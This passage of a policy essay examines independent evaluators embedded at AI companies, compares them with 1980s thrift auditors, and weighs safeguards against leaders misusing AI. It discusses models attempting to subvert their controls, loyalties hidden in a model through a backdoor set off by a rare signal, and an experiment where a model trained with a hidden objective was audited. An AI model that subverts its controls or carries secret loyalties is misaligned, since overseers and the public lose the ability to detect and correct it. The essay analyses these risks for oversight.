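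Apollo also cannot publish what it learns in conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), a detailed review of the terms, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The rules on conversations are the most serious limit on detecting misuse by a leader, since an employee who suspected him would have to speak to the evaluators with the company's knowledge.

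The evaluators are also testing for a different problem, models trying to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions about this: whether training encourages it, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether the model's reasoning would reveal it. A model that a leader had made loyal to himself might never try to subvert anything he controlled. Evaluators who examined its training data could still come across the loyalty, if OpenAI had given them the relevant data. METR's broader access at Anthropic makes such a discovery more likely there.

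Outside investigators also have little time. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, and they acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than people. Evaluators who used a company's own models this way would have a further problem if those models were loyal to its leader.

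### Comparison with the thrifts' auditors

An AI company picks its evaluators, just as a thrift's owner picks the thrift's auditor. The two groups of evaluators with the clearest published terms differ from that auditor mainly in what they can see and say.

| | Thrift's auditor in the 1980s | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the checker | The thrift | Anthropic | OpenAI |
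| What the checker sees | Accounts and loan files | Most of what internal risk staff see | Selected models, data and approved staff |
| What the checker publishes | An opinion on the accounts | Its own findings, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions and limits on staff statements |
| What the checker examines | Whether the accounts follow the rules | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models subvert their controls |

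METR depends mainly on donations, so Anthropic has less financial hold over it than a thrift had over the partner who ran its audit. Other evaluators have closer ties to AI companies. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Claude. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's work. Goodfire's position resembles that of Jack Atchison, the Lincoln auditor whom Keating later hired. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosure and cooling-off periods.

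These evaluators can state publicly what they could not examine, a right Apollo insisted on. This gives them an advantage over the thrifts' auditors, whose clean opinions gave regulators no information about what a client had withheld. But AI evaluators have no agreed standards, while an accountant in 1984 at least had accounting rules to apply. A company that disliked one evaluator's findings could invite a different one next time. Black's point about famous audit firms also applies, because a leader needs only one respected name to reassure outsiders.

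*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The evaluators have similar access but not the same authority, since a bank can't choose its examiners or remove them. Even examiners were not enough in the thrift crisis, partly because their superiors often failed to act on their findings.

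### Safeguards against the people in charge

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson and colleagues also propose safeguards that would apply to a company's own leaders. They recommend rules on what AI may be used for, tests for secret loyalties, and sharing powerful models among several parties so that no small group has sole access.

Published rules let staff and outsiders recognise a breach. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, requires it to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says some specialised models do not fully fit it. A leader could train a private model without this rule, so outsiders would also need to know which models the company runs internally.

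Tests for hidden loyalties have worked in at least one experiment. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This supports giving evaluators deep access, but a leader's hidden loyalty may be harder to find. The objective in the experiment affected the model's behaviour in many situations, whereas a leader could use a backdoor to make a loyalty appear only in response to a rare signal.

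It might be easier to check the people who train the model. A company could require two people from different departments to approve any change to a model's training, keep a record that the chief executive cannot edit, and let evaluators inspect that record. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or disprove them. Evaluators could test a claim such as "no executive can alter a model alone" in the same way. This would test the company's protection against its leader, which no present arrangement clearly requires evaluators to do.

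Such checks are hard to carry out because people can read only a tiny share of what a company's agents do. Extra approvals would also slow a company down while its rivals carried on, which is an argument for requiring them by law of every large developer. But evaluators would not have to read everything. They could focus on changes to training and large, unexplained uses of computing power, which are far less common than ordinary agent actions. A leader would find it hard to build a secret model without either.

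Secrecy is a harder problem, because the information that would reveal a hidden loyalty is also what competitors most want. The companies have discussed having their own employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Watching the evaluators would protect trade secrets, but it would also show the company which employees had talked to them. Giving several parties access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra would prevent any single leader from having exclusive access, but it would also give criminals more places to steal the model from.

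These checks don't work if the government is on the leader's side. A president allied with an AI company could appoint compliant auditors or ignore what honest ones found. Keating benefited from a milder version when a new chairman took over the thrift regulator and the case against Lincoln stalled. The White House now leads the work on the accord, so a company leader allied with the president would have little to fear from the accord.

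Dividing oversight among Congress, the courts, the states and independent evaluators would make it harder for a company to capture. California, for example, brought its lawsuit while the federal government preferred voluntary commitments. But states have fewer experts than the companies they oversee, and Congress could override their laws, which would leave federal officials as the main public check.
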